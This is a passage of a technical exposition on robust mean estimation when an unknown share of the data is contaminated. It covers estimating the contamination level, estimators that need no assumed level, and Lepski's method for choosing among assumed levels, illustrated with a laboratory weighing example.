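The margin is small because of where Kohl put the bad values. The mean's error grows with the square of their distance. By the formula he used, it would be 2.35 if they were four standard deviations out, while the error of each clipped estimator stays below 1.47 even in the worst case. Values that far out are also easier to detect, so a rule of testing first and then using the mean probably does worst somewhere between Kohl's distance and four standard deviations. In Kohl's samples, the rule would have used the mean more than nine times in ten. There is little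 reason to risk using this rule for routine data, because the clipped estimators lose little accuracy on clean data and need no test.

Larger samples make the tests more powerful. Among 10,000 readings, 500 values between 2.45 and 2.46 would be obvious. But a test can only show that something is wrong. Two Gaussians 0.13 grams apart can both produce the same mixture, and a large enough sample will show that this mixture is not normal, but not which mean is right. We learn even less about ε when the data pass a test, because ε has a lower confidence bound but no upper one. Kohl suggests testing for approximate rather than exact normality, though in 2005 he knew of no such version of these tests.

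### Estimating the level with the help of irreducibility

The user can estimate the level by adding an assumption about Q. The most common assumption, irreducibility, comes from mixture proportion estimation, the problem of finding the share of a known component in a mixture when the other component is unknown. Q is irreducible with respect to P if one cannot write Q as a mixture of P and something else. Under this assumption, the smallest compatible level is the true one.

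Q can be irreducible even when the bad readings lie close to the good ones. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two Gaussians with different means, where Q is irreducible if its variance is no larger than that of P. The two overlap everywhere, but far enough out on one side the density of Q becomes negligible compared with that of P. The evidence about the contamination level therefore lies in a tail, where a sample contains few observations.

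Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that if the assumption is false, so that Q contains a share a of P, the standard methods converge to ε(1 − a) instead of ε. The estimate is too low, and more data do not correct it.

For setting β this shortfall can be harmless. In the example of the scale with a standard deviation of 2 grams, the estimate would be 2.5% instead of 5%. The data really are also a 2.5% contaminated sample from the same P, so an estimator tuned for 2.5% keeps its guarantee. The shortfall matters when the share itself is the object. Zhu and colleagues describe three such cases:

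- A gamma-ray detector records particles from a source such as cesium-137 together with background radiation. The background covers all the energies of the source, so the methods attribute some of it to the source. Inspectors looking for nuclear material need this share.
- A company knows what its past buyers look like and wants to predict how many people in a new population will buy. No set of customer features makes a purchase certain, so the non-buyers partly resemble buyers and the prediction comes out too high.
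- Health officials estimate how common a condition is from people who report it. If people with every kind of background underreport it, as may happen with smoking or partner violence, irreducibility fails again.

Their remedy requires the user to know, from outside the data, the highest probability within some region that an observation belongs to the known component. In the example of the wide scale, the laboratory would have to know that a reading of almost exactly 50 grams is sound with probability 97.4%. Multiplying this by the lowest density ratio, 0.975, gives the true sound share of 95%. The laboratory could learn the 97.4% only by checking readings near 50 grams, which look the least suspicious. If the user supplies too loose an upper bound on this probability, the large-sample bias is no worse than it was without the remedy.

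*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) notes that some researchers assume the proportion is known, while others leave the identifying condition out of their algorithm and invoke it only afterwards to justify the result.

### Restricting the form of the bad data

One can also assume more about Q. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) proves that the share of bad observations is identifiable if they follow a shifted copy of a known density. If the faulty scale also has a different spread, the fitted share and shift need not describe any real group of readings. The two-groups model of large-scale testing restricts the outliers in a related way, and Kotekal and Gao (2024) show in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* that it allows consistent estimation of the center.

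*Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* (2025) estimates the contaminated share when the sound data are continuous and the bad data are exact values that recur, such as readings from a scale whose display is stuck at 57.3 grams. If the scale rounds to a tenth of a gram, however, sound readings also repeat, so repetition no longer identifies the bad ones.

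A weaker assumption is that the outliers lie mostly where the model has low density. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026) use this assumption in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* to estimate ε together with the model. They raise the model's density to a power γ and average it over the observations. Outliers in the tails add almost nothing to this average, so it is lower than it would be for clean data by about a fraction ε. In large samples, with the model's parameters at their true values, the estimate tends to ε(1 − ρ/C), where ρ is the average over the outliers and C is the average over the clean observations.

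The table applies this formula, with γ = 0.5, to five kinds of bad readings that each make up 5% of the laboratory's data. It assumes that the true weight is known.

| The bad 5% | Smallest compatible level | Estimate of Fujisawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 g too high | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All 2.45 g too high | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Centered on 52 g, standard deviation 1 g | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Centered on 50 g, standard deviation 2 g | 2.5% | 1.5% |
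| Centered on 50 g, standard deviation 1 g | 0% | 0% |

The estimate is right for gross errors, which almost any method would find. When the contaminating readings are centered on 52 grams, the estimate is about half the true level, although these readings still pull the mean upward.

### Clean samples, audits and repeated labels

Sound knowledge from outside the data set is more reliable. Blanchard and colleagues assume a clean sample throughout, so the user need not specify P but must still assume irreducibility. If the same Q also contaminates the clean sample, at a level α, comparing the two samples yields a contamination level of at most (ε − α)/(1 − α), which is 3.1% when ε = 5% and α = 2%. If both samples come from the same faulty scale, it is zero. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues also combine a clean sample with a contaminated one to detect anomalies, and they try nine estimators of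 the anomaly share for cases where nobody can supply an upper bound on it.

An audit can supply an upper bound on the contamination level ε. If a laboratory picks 59 readings at random, verifies each one independently and finds no error, it can be 95% confident that ε is below 5%. No calculation on the unverified readings could give that assurance. The bound holds only if the readings are chosen at random and the auditor can recognize a bad one.

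Where the data are labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", a second person's label is often easier to get than verification. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) treats wrong labels as a mixture problem, and there too the proportions cannot be recovered without an extra condition. Repeated labeling relies instead on the condition that labelers make their mistakes independently. If two people each mislabel a fraction ε of the items, they disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of them, so a disagreement rate of 9.5% points to an error rate of 5%. Suppose instead that both still mislabel 5%, but that 3% of the items are so misleading that both get them wrong. They then disagree on only 3.9% of the items, and the same formula gives an error rate of 2%. The estimate misses the shared mistakes because they produce no disagreement, and further labels from similar people would repeat them.

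## Estimators that do not ask for the contamination level

Computing the median does not require knowing the contamination level ε, and the median's error is within a constant factor of the best possible for every small ε. Some other estimators also work without ε, but they require something else in its place, such as the spread of the uncontaminated data or the assumption that errors are symmetric.

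### The median's guarantee

For Gaussian readings with a standard deviation of 1, Luo and Gao bound the median's error, with probability at least 95%, by

√(2.1π)·(1.36/√n + ε),

as long as 1/√n + ε is small. This is the formula behind the margins of 0.16 and 0.035 grams for 10,000 weighings.

The proof works with ranks instead of distances. Let m be the sample median, θ the true weight and Q(x) the probability that a bad reading is at most x. A reading from the contaminated distribution is at most x with probability

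F(x) = (1 − ε)Φ(x − θ) + εQ(x).

A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, guarantees with 95% probability that the share of the sample below any point is within 1.36/√n of F at that point. Half the sample lies below m, so F(m) is within 1.36/√n of one half. Q(m) is between 0 and 1, so it differs from one half by at most one half. Rearranging gives

|Φ(m − θ) − 1/2| ≤ (1.36/√n + ε/2)/(1 − ε).

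Contamination therefore moves the median's rank among the sound readings by about ε/2 at most, however far off the bad readings are. The bell curve has height about 1/√(2π) near its center, so a change of δ in rank moves the median by about √(2π)·δ. The error is then about √(2π)·(1.36/√n + ε/2).

Luo and Gao's bound is looser than the rank argument in two places. The 2.1 allows for the curve being lower away from its peak. Using ε instead of ε/2 makes the bound cover adversarial contamination too, because an adversary can change the median's rank by ε by moving readings from one side of it to the other. For 10,000 readings with ε = 0.05 under Huber's model, the margin is 0.10 grams by the rank argument and 0.16 grams by Luo and Gao's bound.

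### Adapting in rate and adapting in constants

The median adapts in rate because its bound is a constant multiple of the minimax rate 1/√n + ε. This is a weak requirement, since discarding nine in ten readings at random and taking the median of the rest would also satisfy it, even though the sampling noise would be about three times as large.

An estimator that adapts in constants would exactly match the best achievable error at each contamination level, at least in large samples. The median does not, since its efficiency on clean Gaussian data is only 2/π, or about 64%. Huber's estimator with c = 0.718 is more efficient than the median on such data but less efficient than the mean. Most data-driven tuning methods are attempts to recover this lost precision.

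### The Tukey median

With many coordinates, even adapting in rate becomes difficult. The Tukey median adapts in rate by measuring how central a point is in every direction. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. With one coordinate, it is the ordinary median.

Suppose the sound data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and ignore sampling noise. Every boundary through the true mean has half the sound data on each side, so the true mean has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2. The Tukey median is at least as deep. If it lies a distance t from the true mean, the region beyond it contains a share 1 − Φ(t) of the sound data and at most all of the bad data. It follows that

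(1 − ε)/2 ≤ (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(t)) + ε, or Φ(t) − 1/2 ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.05, the distance t is at most 0.13 regardless of the number of dimensions, while the coordinate-wise median can be off by 0.66 in 100 dimensions.

Sampling noise adds a term of order √(d/n) in d dimensions. Chen and colleagues proved the resulting bound, √(d/n) + ε up to a constant, and showed that no estimator has a better rate. They believed this was the first error bound for the Tukey median under Huber contamination. Kamath states the same rate for adversarial contamination at levels below one quarter.

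This estimator is hard to compute. To find the depth of a single candidate among 100 points in ten dimensions, a direct search would try a boundary through each of the 1.9 trillion sets of nine data points. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard in high dimensions, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always works. Fast methods such as the filter guarantee an error of order ε√log(1/ε) instead of ε. Kamath cites evidence that no fast algorithm can remove the extra factor, which is about 1.7 at ε = 0.05.

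### Known spread in place of a known level

The filter's stopping rule uses the assumed level β, but the user can replace it with a rule that requires only the spread of the sound data, not the true contamination level ε. If a share ε of the readings lies a distance D from the rest, it moves the average by εD and adds about εD² to the variance, so a shift of Δ adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. If the user deletes points until the variance is at most v above the model's, the remaining bad points can shift the average by at most about √(εv).

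Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, estimate the mean by deleting as few points as possible, subject to a limit on the spread of the remaining points. In every direction, the sum of the remaining points' squared deviations from their own average, divided by the original sample size n, may be at most c²σ², where σ² is the known variance and c² is at least 1.5.

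In the laboratory σ is 1 gram, so the limit is 1.5. With all five bad readings 10 grams too high, the left-hand side is 5.7. Deleting four of them lowers it to 1.9, which is still above the limit, so the rule deletes the fifth as well. But if the bad readings are only 3.4 grams too high, the left-hand side is just under 1.5 before any deletion. The rule then keeps every reading, and the average is 0.17 grams too high. The median would be off by 0.066 grams.

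Liu and colleagues prove that if ε + τ is below one third, where τ is a tolerance the user chooses, then with probability at least 95% the estimate is within (4 + 3c)σ√(ε + τ) of the average of the sound points. The rate √ε is the best possible when only the variance is bounded. The theorem is less informative for samples of ordinary size. At ε = 5% and τ = 1%, the bound is almost two standard deviations, and in ten dimensions the proof requires more than 100 million observations.

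The user must also know σ. If the laboratory believes that its scale has a standard deviation of 2 grams, the limit becomes 6. The five readings that are 10 grams too high then pass, and the estimate is as poor as the mean. When the user knows neither ε nor σ, it can be impossible for an estimator to adapt, even if it only has to match the optimal rate.

A limit of 1.5σ² is too generous for Gaussian data, where an error close to ε is possible if the allowed excess is small. The filter's usual limit, about 1 + 3β log(1/β), is tighter but brings back the assumed level. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, use a limit that depends only on the dimension and the sample size,

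(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

with t = 10. It is an upper bound on the largest variance, in any direction, that chance produces in clean Gaussian data.

They tested both limits on 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% of the points bad. The usual limit was 1.69 and theirs was 5.99. At this sample size, the sound points alone have a variance of about 4 in their most variable direction, so the filter with the usual limit keeps deleting good data after it should have stopped. The average error was 13.5 for that filter, 2.5 for the plain mean, and 1.07 for the filter with the new limit. A related method, quantum entropy scoring, scores points using several high-variance directions at once, and the new limit reduced its error from 20.8 to 1.04. Averaging only the 450 sound points would give an error of about 1.05, so both methods with the new limit did about as well as possible.

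### Trimming chosen from the data

The Tukey median and these stopping rules deal with many dimensions. With a single quantity to estimate, statisticians tried much earlier to let the data choose the tuning. Jaeckel (1971), in *Some Flexible Estimates of Location*, starts with a family of estimators, estimates the variance of each from the data and uses the one with the smallest estimate. For the trimmed mean that cuts a share α from each end, the variance is easy to estimate:

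1. Replace each reading that was cut by the nearest reading that was kept.
2. Compute the variance of the resulting list.
3. Divide it by (1 − 2α)², and by n.

Jaeckel proved that, for symmetric distributions, choosing the trimmed mean with the smallest estimated variance works as well in large samples as knowing in advance which trimmed mean is best. The rule needs only the variance of each trimmed mean under the distribution that produced the readings. This can be estimated without separating sound readings from bad ones, so the rule does not require ε, which cannot be determined from the data.

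Using the data to choose the trimming share loses little precision. In *Adaptive Choice of Trimming Proportions*, Jurečková, Koenker and Welsh (1994) found that it changes the estimate by an amount of order n^(−3/4), while the estimate's own error is of order n^(−1/2). If the weights fall off smoothly instead of being cut sharply, the change is only of order 1/n. They add that the variance changes little with the share, so a slightly wrong choice barely increases it. In Hertzsprung's simulations of Gaussian samples of 24, reproduced in an ETH Zurich teaching script, the variance multiplied by 24 is 1.01 after cutting one reading from each end, 1.10 after cutting four and 1.18 after cutting six.

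The bootstrap is another way to estimate the variances. The user draws many new samples from the observed readings, with replacement, computes each trimmed mean on every new sample, and sees which one varies least. Léger and Romano (1990), in *Bootstrap Choice of Tuning Parameters*, discuss this method for general tuning parameters and report that it works for choosing the trimming share when the distribution is symmetric. Cross-validation, which judges each estimator by how well it predicts readings left out of the calculation, fails on the same problem. This is probably because a left-out reading differs from any reasonable estimate mainly through its own noise, which hides the small differences between estimators.

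### Why a small variance can hide a large bias

Jaeckel's rule needs symmetry because without it the error can include bias as well as variance. The table compares two kinds of contamination in large samples. In the first, 5% of the readings are off by 10 grams, half too high and half too low. In the second, 10% of the readings come from a scale whose display is stuck at 52 grams. Variances are multiplied by n.

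| Share cut from each end | Errors of 10 g both ways: variance | Display stuck at 52 g: variance | Display stuck at 52 g: bias in grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 5.95 | 1.26 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 1.30 | 1.40 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1.26 | 1.64 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 1.35 | 1.58 | 0.15 |
| 50% (the median) | 1.74 | 1.98 | 0.14 |

Jaeckel's rule works well in the first case. It cuts about 10% from each end and reduces the variance from 5.95 to 1.26. That equals the lowest worst-case variance a clipped estimator can have at 5% contamination, and the laboratory gets it without supplying the contamination level.

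In the second case the rule selects the plain mean, which has the smallest variance and almost the largest bias. With 10,000 readings, the laboratory would report a standard error of 0.011 grams for a result that is wrong by 0.20 grams. The median has a larger variance, but at this sample size its typical error is only 0.14 grams. A thousand identical readings would look suspicious, but spreading them over a few hundredths of a gram would hide the repetition and hardly change the table.

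Bootstrap versions have the same weakness. The new samples contain the same share of bad readings as the original, so the estimates vary around the wrong value, and their variation can't be used to detect the shift.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, allow for asymmetric contamination and minimize criteria that combine variance and bias, such as approximate quantiles of the error. This treats the problem correctly, but the bias they use is the worst case over a contamination neighborhood whose size is the contamination level, so the user must again assume a level.

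### A cutoff that adjusts itself

Gervini and Yohai (2002), in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, choose a cutoff by comparing the data with the model. Regression fits a line or a more general formula to the data, and the residuals are the distances between the observations and the fit. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the regression with a method that has a high breakdown point, and divide the residuals by a robust estimate of their spread.
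2. Compare the sizes of the residuals with what a normal distribution predicts, looking only beyond a fixed point such as 2.5 standard deviations.
3. Find the largest amount by which the share of residuals above some size exceeds the predicted share.
4. Drop that share of the observations, starting with the largest residuals, and apply ordinary least squares to the rest.

If 5% of the observations are 10 standard deviations off, the largest excess is about 5%, and the method drops about the right number of observations. On clean Gaussian data, the excess shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The cutoff then grows without limit and the estimate approaches that of least squares, so the estimator is fully efficient. It also keeps the high breakdown point of the first fit.

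That combination misses bad readings nearer the center, although it seems to recover everything the median gives up. For a single quantity such as the weight, the first fit is a robust estimate of the center. The stuck display produces readings 2 grams too high, below the 2.5 at which the comparison starts. Because of these readings, fewer than predicted lie farther out, so the method finds no excess and returns roughly the mean, which is 0.20 grams too high.

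A lower starting point would not remove the conflict between full efficiency and robustness. In large samples, an estimator that is fully efficient on clean Gaussian data must differ from the mean there by much less than the sampling noise. When the number of bad readings is only of order √n and they lie where sound readings also occur, the contaminated data are so similar to clean data that the estimator stays close to the mean on both. For a contamination radius r = 0.5 and bad readings about 2.45 grams too high, its squared error times n is then about 2.5, while that of the best clipped estimator for this radius never exceeds 1.64. No estimator can both stay within 1.64 at this radius and match the mean's 1.00 on clean data, so adapting in constants is impossible when contamination may fall on one side.

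### Weighting blocks by their spread

Minsker and Ndaoud (2020), in *Robust and efficient mean estimation*, also aim for full efficiency on clean data, but without assuming that the data are Gaussian. They divide N observations into k blocks of equal size and compute the mean and the standard deviation of each block. The estimate is a weighted average of the block means, with weights proportional to

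1/(standard deviation)^p,

where p is at least 1. A bad reading far from the others raises the standard deviation of its block, so the block loses weight.

Suppose the laboratory forms ten blocks of ten, and each of the five bad readings falls in a different block. If the bad readings are 1,000 grams too high, they raise the means of those blocks by 100 grams and the standard deviations from about 1 gram to about 300. With p = 1, a contaminated block gets about 1/300 of the weight of a clean one, and the estimate is 0.33 grams too high. With p = 2, it gets 1/90,000 of the weight, and the error is about 0.001 grams. If the bad readings are only 10 grams too high, the error is 0.24 grams with p = 1 and 0.09 grams with p = 2.

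The median of the block means, the best-known estimator built from blocks, fails in this example because it requires a majority of clean blocks and only half are clean. Minsker and Ndaoud's method requires only some fixed positive share of the blocks to be clean.

They prove that, on clean data, the weighted estimate has the same large-sample variance as the mean. This requires both the number of blocks and the block size to grow, with blocks large enough to control a small bias. If the data have a finite third moment, it is enough for the block size to grow faster than the number of blocks. The median of block means has a large-sample variance π/2 times that of the mean, the same ratio as for the ordinary median on Gaussian data.

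The assumed level enters through k, since the proof requires more blocks than outliers. When the number of outliers is unknown, Minsker and Ndaoud try k = 2, 4, 8 and so on. They stop at the first k for which a typical block standard deviation is not much larger than a rough estimate of the spread. "Typical" here means the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values and so on the cleanest blocks. The rough estimate may be as low as a twentieth of the true spread or as high as four times it, and they show how to obtain one from the contaminated data under mild conditions. For between 2 and N/4 outliers, the error is at most a constant times

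σ(√(s/N) + √ε),

where s sets the failure probability, which falls roughly as e^(−s).

This is adaptation in rate for data with finite variance. The guarantee is weaker than the median's on Gaussian data, where the contamination term is ε instead of √ε, but on skewed data the median does not converge to the mean. The two theorems cover different procedures. The proof of full efficiency assumes no outliers and a growing number of blocks k that the user sets in advance. The bound for an unknown number of outliers has an unspecified constant and does not establish efficiency. On clean data the search would usually stop at the smallest k, whereas the efficiency theorem requires k to grow.

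Minsker and Ndaoud simulated skewed samples of 2,500 observations and replaced 0, 50, 100 or 150 of them with 1,000. Without outliers, p = 1 was slightly more accurate on average than p = 2, though p = 2 had the smallest maximum error of any method they tried. As the number of outliers grew, p = 2 became more accurate than p = 1, and both were clearly more accurate than the median of block means, even with about as many outliers as blocks. They fixed the number of blocks in each test, at values from 25 to 200, so the results do not show how well the search for k works.

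### Wrong assumed levels in practice

Anderson and Phillips tested how much assuming the wrong contamination level matters in high dimensions. They kept the true level at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%, using four combinations of sound data and contamination. The table summarizes the methods that take a level as input.

| Method | What the assumed level controls | Effect of a wrong level |
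|---|---|---|
| Filter with the corrected limit | A small allowance when choosing points to delete | Almost none |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected limit | How many points each round deletes | Almost none |
| The same, halting early | How many points each round deletes | Worse if the level is too low |
| Projected gradient descent | The largest weight any one point may have | Worse if the level is too low |
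| Trimmed mean in each coordinate | The share cut from each end | Worse as the level rises, in two of the four settings |

The first two methods stop when the variance falls below a threshold that does not depend on the assumed contamination level. If the assumed level is low, quantum entropy scoring deletes fewer points per round, but it runs more rounds and reaches about the same result. Stopping before the variance reaches the threshold removes this protection.

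Projected gradient descent adjusts a weight on each point step by step to make the variance small. If the assumed contamination level is β, no weight may exceed 1/((1 − 2β)n), so at least a share 1 − 2β of the points must keep some weight. At β = 1%, the method can discard at most 2% of the points, even though 20% are bad. Its results got worse at such low values of β but stayed almost the same for every β above the true level.

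The coordinate-wise trimmed mean could deteriorate when the level was high. At 46%, it keeps only 8% of the values in each coordinate. In the two settings where it deteriorated, it did worse than the plain mean.

These results are reassuring about stopping rules based on variance, but the experiment did not severely test the effect of the assumed level. The standard setup has 500 points, 400 of them sound, in 500 dimensions. Even a method that removed every bad point would have an error of about 1.1 from sampling noise, while the contamination term ε√log(1/ε) is only about 0.25. Anderson and Phillips also averaged over five runs, which makes small differences hard to see. They took the contamination from difficult examples in the literature instead of using the worst case for each method and level.

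The spread of the uncontaminated data was also easier to handle than it often is in practice. A separate experiment used image data whose spread was unknown. The task was to estimate the average of cat pictures contaminated with dog pictures, after a neural network had turned each picture into a list of numbers. The filter failed badly. Quantum entropy scoring came close to the average of the cat pictures alone, but the experiment used the version that halts early, which needs an assumed contamination level at least as high as the true one. Users of such methods can choose a cautious level or apply Lepski's method, which selects one by comparing the answers at many levels.

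## Lepski's method: choosing among assumed levels by agreement

Users who don't know how much of their data is contaminated can run an estimator at many assumed levels and compare the answers. The answers at levels above the actual level ε are all close to the truth, and therefore to one another. Lepski's method uses this agreement to choose a level. The resulting error is at most about three times the bound for known ε.

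### From unknown smoothness to unknown contamination

Oleg Lepski published the method between 1991 and 1993 for a problem unrelated to outliers. He wanted to estimate the height of a curve at one point by averaging the noisy measurements in a window around it. A wider window averages away more noise but also flattens the curve's bends. How wide the window can safely be depends on how smooth the curve is, which the statistician does not know. Every window narrower than some unknown limit is safe, and the widest safe window is the most accurate. Lepski's method widens the window until the new average differs from the earlier ones by more than noise could explain.

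Assumed contamination levels have the same structure in the opposite direction. An estimator's error bound f(β) holds whenever the assumed level β is at least the true level ε, and the bound is smallest at β = ε. Jain and colleagues reduce the problem to a puzzle about a tracking tag for lost objects. The user chooses a distance, and the tag reports a position within that distance of the object. If the distance is too small, the reported position may be anywhere. The user must locate the object from the positions reported for all distances. The solution does not rely on any property of contamination, so it applies to any procedure that becomes more accurate as a parameter is lowered, until the procedure fails at some unknown point.

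### The rule and its guarantee

The method has four steps:

1. Start from the largest level the estimator can handle, β_max, and divide repeatedly by a fixed factor, such as 2, to get a grid of levels.
2. Compute the estimate at each level.
3. Let a level β pass if its estimate lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate at every larger level β′ on the grid.
4. Report the estimate at the smallest level that passes.

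In this example, f(β) = β, the true value is 0 and the contamination level is 0.05. The table shows five estimates and, for each assumed level, the comparison that comes closest to failing or, if any fail, the one that fails by the most.

| Level β | Estimate | Compared with level | Difference | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
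| 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.075 |

The estimate at 0.025 is far from the others, so the rule keeps 0.05 and returns −0.04. In this example, a user who knew ε would have chosen the same estimate.

The proof of the guarantee needs only the triangle inequality. Write x for the truth, x_β for the estimate at level β, and |a − b| for the distance between two points, in any number of dimensions. Suppose for now that ε is on the grid. For every level β above ε,

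|x_β − x_ε| ≤ |x_β − x| + |x − x_ε| ≤ f(β) + f(ε),

so ε passes. The selected level β̂ is the smallest that passes, so it is at most ε. If it is below ε, it passed a comparison with ε, which means that

|x_β̂ − x| ≤ |x_β̂ − x_ε| + |x_ε − x| ≤ f(β̂) + f(ε) + f(ε) ≤ 3f(ε).

The rule may therefore accept an estimate from a level that is too low, but only if it lies close to a good estimate. Suppose the five estimates are 0.30, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.125. The last comes from level 0.025, where the estimator has no guarantee. It differs from the estimate at level 0.05 by 0.075, the most allowed, and it passes the other comparisons easily. The rule reports 0.125, whose error is 2.5 times f(ε). This is the largest error possible here when each level is half the previous one, f is proportional to β and ε is on the grid, because f(β̂) is then at most half of f(ε).

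A variant reduces the factor to 2. It draws a ball of radius f(β) around each estimate x_β, finds the smallest level for which the balls at that level and all larger ones have a point in common, and reports any such point. The truth lies in every ball at level ε or above, so the chosen level is at most ε, and the reported point lies in the ball around x_ε. Since the truth also lies in that ball, which has radius f(ε), the reported point is within 2f(ε) of the truth.

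In one dimension, the balls are intervals. In the first example, the four intervals for assumed levels from 0.4 down to 0.05 all overlap between −0.02 and 0.01, a range that contains the true value. The interval for 0.025 lies outside that range. In the second example, all five intervals have only the point 0.10 in common. Using that point as the estimate gives an error of exactly 2f(ε), compared with 2.5f(ε) for the rule that compares pairs.

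No rule that uses only the estimates and f can guarantee a factor smaller than 2. Jain and colleagues prove this with two levels. Suppose the levels are 0.4 and 0.004, f(β) = β again, and the estimates are 0 and 0.404, respectively. The truth may be 0.4 with ε = 0.004, since both estimates are then within their bounds. It may also be −0.4 with ε = 0.4, in which case the estimate at 0.004 has no guarantee. A rule with factor c must give an answer within 0.004c of 0.4 and within 0.4c of −0.4. The two possible truths are 0.8 apart, so 0.404c is at least 0.8 and c is at least 1.98. Making the lower level smaller brings this bound arbitrarily close to 2. The limit does not apply to rules that also use the data.

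Finding a common point is easy in one dimension but takes more work in many. For this reason, Depersin and Lecué (2019), in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, compare pairs and accept the factor 3. They also describe a search that starts at the highest, most cautious level, works down, and stops at the first disagreement. The guarantee still holds because every level from ε upward passes when the bounds hold. Stopping early also saves the user from running the estimator at lower levels.

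### How many levels to try

The true level ε usually falls between two grid levels. The next grid level above it then replaces ε in the proof, so with levels a factor θ apart the guarantee becomes 3f(θε). Covering the range from 0.4 down to 0.001 takes 10 runs with θ = 2 and 64 runs with θ = 1.1. If f is proportional to β, the guarantee is 6f(ε) with θ = 2 and 3.3f(ε) with θ = 1.1.

Very low levels are not worth trying, because sampling noise dominates the bound there. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-one robust estimator of the Gaussian mean*, stop when the level has fallen to about √(p/n) times its starting value, where p is the number of coordinates and n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations in ten dimensions, a halving grid has about five levels.

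A coarse grid is safe only if f changes moderately from one level to the next. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, state the method for any estimator with a known bound and use a grid on which the parameter doubles. In their application the parameter is γ = 1/(1 − 2ε) and the bound grows like exp(Cγ²) for a constant C, so doubling γ quadruples the exponent. With 25% contamination γ is 2, and if C were 1, doubling γ would raise the exponential factor from e⁴, about 55, to e¹⁶, about 9 million. Their theorem still holds, since it allows any constant that depends only on how far ε is from one half, but a finer grid would increase the bound much less.

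Kotekal and Gao face a similar difficulty in large-scale testing, where up to nearly half of n test statistics may be contaminated. Their error bound rises steeply as the number of contaminated statistics, k, approaches n/2. They can safely double k from one assumed level to the next up to n/8, but near n/2 they instead halve the remaining distance, n/2 − k. With 10,000 statistics, this reduces the number of levels from nearly 5,000 to about 15, and each level requires solving an optimization problem.

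### The chance that a bound fails

Jain and colleagues treat the bounds as certain. In practice, each holds only with probability 1 − δ, and the proof needs all the bounds from ε upward to hold at once. The chance that at least one of m bounds fails is at most mδ. If ten bounds each hold with 95% probability, this guarantees only a 50% chance that all ten hold. To guarantee 95% this way, each bound must hold with 99.5% probability. The calculation does not require the runs to be independent, so the user can compute all the estimates from the same data.

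For estimators whose errors have thin tails, the extra confidence loosens the error bound only slightly. Dalalyan and Minasyan replace log(4/δ) by log(4m/δ) in the noise part of their bound, where m is the number of levels. With ten dimensions, five levels and δ = 0.05, this raises the noise part by about 5%. The estimator of Diakonikolas and colleagues is affected more, because it needs a sample proportional to 1/δ, so dividing δ by ten requires ten times the data.

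Depersin and Lecué's estimator contains a randomized optimization step that fails one time in ten, and repeating the step u times reduces the chance of failure to 10⁻ᵘ. With few repetitions at the cautious settings and more at the others, the whole search takes little longer than reading the data, but still fails roughly one time in ten. To make failure exponentially unlikely, they let the running time grow with the square of the sample size.

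Sometimes we don't have to add up the bounds' failure probabilities. In Kotekal and Gao's proof for a known variance, a single event guarantees the bounds at all values of k, whether the grid has 15 levels or 5,000. The event is that a certain average over the data stays close to its expected value at all frequencies.

### The error bound must be known

Lepski's method requires the user to supply f, including its constants, instead of ε. A theorem that gives the error only up to an unspecified constant factor is not enough, because step 3 compares distances with numerical values of f.

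If the user in the first example believes that f(β) = β/2, the estimates at 0.4 and 0.2 still differ by 0.45, but the rule now allows only 0.30, so 0.2 fails. The levels 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 fail too, because an f that is too small makes good estimates appear to contradict one another. The rule falls back on 0.4 and reports 0.30, an error six times the true f(ε), although a much better estimate was on the list.

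If the user instead believes that f(β) = 8β, the estimates at 0.05 and 0.025 may differ by up to 0.60. They differ by 0.54, so the rule accepts the worthless estimate of 0.50. Its error is ten times the true f(ε), which is still within the guarantee of 24 times the true f(ε). The proof still holds when f is too large, although the guarantee is weaker, but it fails when f is too small.

The 100 weighings show how large f must be in a real problem. A trimmed mean that cuts a share β of the readings from each end has its worst bias when a share β of the readings is bad and every bad reading is far too heavy. The lower cut then removes a share q = β/(1 − β) of the sound readings, and the bias is φ(z)/(1 − q), where z is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The table gives this worst bias and the actual errors when 5% of the readings are bad, all in grams and without sampling noise.

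| Share cut from each end | Worst bias at ε = β | Error if bad readings are 10 g too high | Error if they are 100 g too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.36 | 3.2 |

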